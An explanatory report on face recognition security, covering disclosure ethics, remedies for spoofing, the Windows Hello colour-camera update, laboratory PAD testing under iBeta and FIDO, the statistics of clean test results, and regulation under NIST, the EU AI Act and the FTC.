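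Anything the researcher publishes for protesters will also reach the police, who can then train their system to recognise people wearing the pattern. The fairest course is probably to publish the pattern's failures as prominently as its successes, and to tell the city and the public at the same time that the cameras can miss people, so that the supplier does not find out before the people its system records.

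### A silent supplier and a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses face recognition terminals to control the doors to its wards and drug stores. A researcher finds a flaw, similar to one Kaspersky found in ZKTeco's terminals, that lets anyone on the hospital's network enrol their own face. The supplier does not answer her emails. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* lists a supplier's failure to respond as a reason to publish earlier than planned. But the hospital may not be able to replace its terminals quickly, and its patients did not choose them.

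*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) distinguishes between disclosing a new flaw and notifying the owners of vulnerable machines. If the supplier ignores the disclosure, the researcher can still notify the hospital. The hospital can then put the terminals on a separate network, or use guards or key cards at the most sensitive doors, without the supplier's help.

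A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help a researcher reach more owners of affected systems. CERT/CC may warn critical infrastructure sites before publication if it believes they are at risk. If a supplier does not reply, CERT/CC also tries to alert others further down the supply chain, according to its document *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

Private warnings probably won't reach some hospitals, especially if other companies sell the terminals under their own names. So the researcher also needs to publish a warning that names the products, explains what an attacker could do and tells owners how to protect themselves. If the supplier denies the flaw, she does not have to publish an exploit to prove the flaw exists. CERT/CC can try to verify her report privately, and it publishes suppliers' statements even when the suppliers disagree with its assessment.

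The case for silence is stronger when nobody can act on the warning. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a hypothetical medical implant that extends patients' lives by an average of ten years. Researchers have found a flaw in it, but nobody can fix it because the maker has gone bankrupt. The scenario also assumes that nobody will ever exploit the flaw and that disclosure would teach the field nothing new. Disclosure might then only frighten patients or lead some to refuse the implant, although they arguably still have a right to know.

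In the hospital, an attack is possible, staff can take precautions, and the terminals can be replaced without surgery. Concern for the consequences and respect for patients' rights are therefore both reasons to issue a warning, but neither justifies releasing a working exploit while the terminals still control the doors.

*Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that government agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Japan issued joint guidance in July 2026 on how software makers and online services should work with outside researchers. The guidance cannot force a supplier to reply, but a hospital buying new terminals could require suppliers to follow it.

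## How weaknesses are fixed and the fixes tested

A fix either removes a flaw or makes it harder to exploit. One error in ZKTeco's door terminals let anyone on the network read private files. Once the company corrects an error like this, the attacker's request fails every time. A live-face check that misses 5% of masks is harder to fix. Retraining might cut the misses to 1%, but some masks will still pass.

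The value of reducing the success rate per attempt from 5% to 1% depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If the attempts are independent and the login locks after five, the attacker's chance of getting in falls from 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With 100 attempts and no lock, the attacker would have about a 63% chance even against the better detector.

Attackers also adapt. In 2010 a young man boarded a flight from Hong Kong to Canada wearing a silicone mask of an elderly man, and a flight attendant noticed how young his hands looked. According to Europol, some shops that sold such masks immediately began offering matching gloves.

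### The remedies and who pays for them

| Remedy | Attacks it addresses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Software errors, such as accepting an untrusted camera | The supplier, and owners who must install it and live with side effects |
| Higher threshold | Strangers and lookalikes, and some morphs; it makes evasion easier | Genuine users, who fail more often |
| Retrained model | Fakes and adversarial images similar to the new training examples; unequal error rates | The supplier, and users who may have to enrol again |
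| Added sensor | Fakes that lack depth, or that look right in only one kind of light | Whoever buys the hardware, and users who wait longer |
| Second factor | Most impersonation, if the system requires both factors | Users, and the staff who help them when they lose one |
| Limited use | Any attack, by reducing what it gains | Users and operators, who lose some functions |
| Withdrawal | All attacks on the live system, but not the misuse of data already stolen | The operator, who must replace it, and its users |

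According to Europol, most research concerns software checks because they cost less than new sensors and intrude less on the user. But they often miss kinds of fakes that were not in their training data.

A software update cannot add a sensor, so fixes that need a new one usually help only people who buy new equipment. Hardware requirements can also remove features that used to work. Enhanced Sign-in Security, which protects Windows Hello's stored templates, accepts only approved sensors. The University of Michigan tells its staff in *Unable to Use External Webcam or Fingerprint Reader for Windows Hello* that external webcams still work for video calls but not for login. Where a computer lacks the required hardware, Petri recommends switching to a PIN, which in effect removes face login from that machine.

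A second factor improves security only if the system requires both factors. Suppose an attacker can pass a face login with a mask 5% of the time and can obtain the victim's PIN 10% of the time, and the two are independent. If the system requires both, the attacker gets in 0.5% of the time. If it accepts either, the attacker gets in 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of the time, so adding the PIN has made the system weaker than face login alone. Many phones and computers accept a PIN instead because people need a way in when face login fails.

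### What a higher threshold costs

In this invented example, a bank's similarity scores follow bell curves. Comparisons between different people average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and genuine logins average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Photographs of the customer held up to the camera average 0.65, with the same standard deviation as genuine logins.

| Threshold | Strangers accepted, per million | Genuine logins rejected | Photographs that pass the matcher |
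|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 32 | 0.6% | 98% |
| 0.45 | 3.4 | 1.9% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 4.8% | 89% |

Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 cuts false matches by a factor of about 110 but makes rejections of genuine users nearly eight times as common. If the bank handles 100,000 genuine logins a day, it would reject about 4,780 of them instead of 620. Nearly nine in ten photographs would still pass the matcher, so the change would not stop the simplest presentation attack. Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, especially in the far tails that determine very low false match rates, so an operator has to measure both error rates on its own users.

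Windows Hello automatically raises its threshold when more people enrol on the same computer, because a stranger then has more faces to match by chance. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*, a guide for Windows 10, gives a false acceptance rate below one in 100,000 and a correct match rate above 95% with one enrolled user. The higher threshold on a shared computer should reject genuine users more often, but the guide does not give the correct match rate for that case.

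People may try to reverse a fix that causes them problems. UK police chiefs withdrew their higher threshold after forces complained about losing leads. Computer owners also tried to undo a change Microsoft made to Windows Hello.

### The Windows Hello update

Microsoft's Windows 10 guide had also stated that a face on a liquid crystal display does not show up in infrared, but the Red Bleed display disproved this.

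Since the April 2025 update, face login has required a colour camera to detect a visible face (Microsoft, 2025). Most computers with Windows Hello already had a colour camera, so Microsoft could add this second sensor to the check without asking anyone to buy one. The new default depends on visible light, as does enhanced anti-spoofing, the optional setting that had stopped Red Bleed.

After the update, face login failed in the dark and when a privacy cover blocked the colour lens. Microsoft had not explicitly connected the update notes or the vulnerability entry to the complaints, so heise online's *Windows* inferred the reason from those two sources. In the notes, Microsoft now calls both failures a "design change for enhanced security".

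Some owners looked for ways to undo the change. One user quoted in TechRadar's *Can't securely login to your PC using facial recognition anymore* had always kept the colour lens covered and now had to uncover it for each login. TechRadar found that the only apparent solution was to uninstall the update. This is a poor option because the update is cumulative, so removing it also removes its other security fixes.

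Others disabled the colour camera in Windows, which restored infrared login but left them without a camera for video calls. Their computers again rely on infrared alone, so they probably have the weakness again, although neither heise online nor Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft has broken Windows Hello facial recognition* reports testing this. heise online could not say how long Microsoft would allow this workaround.

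Tom's Hardware also raised the concern that the change might disadvantage people with darker skin more, since cameras can capture darker faces less well in low light. This is plausible, but the article cites no measurements. Microsoft could settle the question by comparing false rejections across skin tones at several light levels.

Microsoft later made face sign-in easier in low light without dropping the new requirement. Microsoft's *Low light sign-in for Windows Hello facial recognition* describes a Windows 11 feature that brightens the screen to light the user's face. It is on by default and acts only when the infrared camera detects a face but the colour camera doesn't have enough light. It doesn't help people who cover the lens, and anyone it doesn't work for still needs a PIN or fingerprint.

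Hu and colleagues advise anyone evaluating Red Bleed to use a version of Windows from before the update. Their paper supports the claim that Microsoft changed the default, but they report no trials against the patched version and so give no success rate for it. According to the update notes, the colour camera must see a face, but there is no explanation of how Windows compares the colour and infrared images. Testers should therefore replay the original video, try fakes designed for both cameras, and count how many genuine users are rejected in ordinary rooms.

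### Laboratory tests and certification

Suppliers can pay an independent laboratory to test a product under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for presentation attack detection (PAD). The standard covers how to measure and report results, but others must set the pass mark. The conformance clause of a PAD testing standard, reproduced on the Czech site nlfnorm.cz, also covers how testers plan, carry out and report an evaluation.

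The laboratory iBeta therefore set its own levels, which appear in iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*.

| Level | Time | Materials | Successful attacks allowed | Genuine presentations rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours per person or kind of attack | Ordinary home or office equipment, up to $30 | 0% | 15% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 days per person or kind of attack | For example 3D printers and resin or latex masks, up to $300 | 1% | 15% |
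| 3 | 7 days per kind of attack, 4 days per person | Hyper-realistic masks and specialised settings | 5% | 10% |

iBeta normally uses six kinds of attack. In a Level 1 test of the live-face check alone, it aims for 150 attacks of each kind, alternating with 50 genuine presentations. Volunteers pose for photographs or sit for face casts, which produces better fakes than an attacker could make in secret and so a harder test. If the product asks users to blink or smile, the testers adapt the fakes to do so.

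A confirmation letter names the version and device that iBeta tested. It is evidence of conformance with the testing standard rather than a certificate for the product. iBeta used the word "certification" until an audit in March 2019 led it to correct this.

Certification adds a body that sets the requirements and decides whether a product meets them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, covers two certification programmes in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). One is for the biometric part of a login device, and the other is for software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Accredited laboratories test the products. Tests for the second programme involve at least 10,000 verifications and check accuracy across skin tones, ages and genders, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie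 biometric IDV certification program*.

FIDO has repeatedly changed its limits on how often fakes may succeed. A 2018 draft required every kind of fake to succeed less than 50% of the time, and most kinds less than 20%. In 2020 the limit became 7%. A year later FIDO introduced two levels, at 15% and 7%, and it has since reorganised them again. Buyers need to know which version of the requirements a certificate refers to. They should also ask about injection, because the listed scope for selfie checks covers matching and PAD but not injected video, which has its own test specification.

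Google uses test results to limit what a weaker face login may do. Its compatibility rules for Android 14 sort biometric unlocking into three classes. Class 3 may accept at most 7% of the simpler group of fakes, Class 2 at most 20% and Class 1 at most 30%. A Class 1 face login can unlock the phone but cannot approve a payment in a banking app. Only Class 3 can release the cryptographic keys that apps keep in the phone's secure storage. A manufacturer with a cheap camera can still offer face unlock, but its customers have to type a PIN more often.

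### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a laboratory makes 150 independent attempts with one kind of mask and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02

Even if no attempt succeeds, the mask could therefore still work up to about once in 50 attempts. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so the laboratory would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower it to one in 1,000.

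The same calculation can be applied to the higher levels. With a 1% limit and 150 attempts, a system can still pass if one attack succeeds, and the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as 3.1%. With a 5% limit, it can pass if seven succeed, and the true rate could be as high as 8.6%. Level 3 is still the more demanding test because its fakes are much better.

Adding together the attempts from six kinds of attack gives a total of 900 and lowers the upper limit to about 0.33%. This lower limit applies only to an attacker who picks among the six kinds at random rather than using the one that works best.

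Repeated attempts with the same mask are not independent, and neither are repeated Red Bleed attempts on the same volunteer. If the laboratory uses only six masks, and each either always works or never does, the failure of all six rules out only success rates above about 39%.

A result also depends on how many genuine users the product rejected during the test. iBeta once set no limit on this, later capped it at 20% and then lowered the cap to 15% for the first two levels. A detector that rejects one genuine person in seven can therefore pass, though few banks would run it at that setting. If a bank loosens the detector to reject fewer customers, the pass no longer applies to the setting in use. NIST's test of colour-camera software avoided this problem by comparing detectors when each was set to reject 1% of genuine presentations.

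Calculations based on a laboratory's tests do not cover attacks that the laboratory did not try. The listed parts for the Red Bleed display cost about $356, which is above iBeta's limit for Level 2, so a product could have passed Level 2 honestly and still accepted every infrared replay. Schuckers (2025), in slides for the FIDO Alliance, sums up years of detection competitions by saying that PAD is "still not a solved problem".

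### Duties and advertising claims

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4 (2025), set requirements for the online services of US federal agencies, and some private companies also follow them. Organisations that check a new user's face remotely must use PAD and technical controls against injection, such as checks for virtual cameras. They must also examine submitted pictures and video for signs of forgery. For later logins, the guidelines accept a face only together with a physical device that the user holds, such as a phone or security key, so an attacker with a mask that fools the system would still need the victim's device.

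Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, protective measures must address poisoning of training data, tampering with pre-trained models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, which could include model inversion. The article sets no maximum success rate for any of these attacks.

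The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote identification, such as searching street video for a suspect. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so an ordinary face login would not normally have to meet Article 15. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

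Regulators can also act against suppliers for claims they cannot support. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against IntelliVision, a Californian maker of face recognition software. The company had claimed that photographs and videos could not trick its anti-spoofing technology, and that its software had no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for either claim. IntelliVision settled. The resulting order prohibits it from misrepresenting how well its software detects spoofing and requires it to support such claims with competent testing.

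The order governs what IntelliVision says about its product and sets no minimum level of protection. But it makes the statistics of tests with no failures relevant to advertising. If a product withstands 150 attempts with a particular fake, its supplier has good evidence that the fake rarely works, but no evidence that the product is impossible to fool.

### Retesting after a new attack

None of these schemes clearly obliges a supplier to retest an approved product when someone publishes a new attack. iBeta reviews its cap on rejected genuine users every six months, but its explanation gives no expiry date for the letters and mentions no duty to retest. FIDO requires periodic review of its own requirements, and it added deepfake videos to its tests in August 2023. That addition helps with products tested afterwards but does not by itself show whether products already certified can resist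 deepfakes. The AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but a new attack does not modify the system.

Some suppliers voluntarily return for more testing. Regula Forensics had version 6 of its face-checking service tested at Level 1 in October 2024 and Level 2 in March 2025, then had version 7 tested at both levels later in 2025. The later tests followed the release of a new version, not the disclosure of a new attack. iBeta's list includes only version 1.0 of Amazon's Rekognition Face Liveness, with letters from September and October 2023.

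An automatic duty to retest could make a small supplier spend its whole budget on laboratories, because researchers publish many attacks, most of them irrelevant to any given product. A narrower rule could require retesting only when an attack defeats another product with the same sensors and a similar live-face check. Under iBeta's time limits, testing one more kind of fake takes eight hours at Level 1 and two to four days at Level 2. Building a fake as unusual as the infrared display would take longer, but one laboratory could build it once and use it to test every product that relies on infrared.
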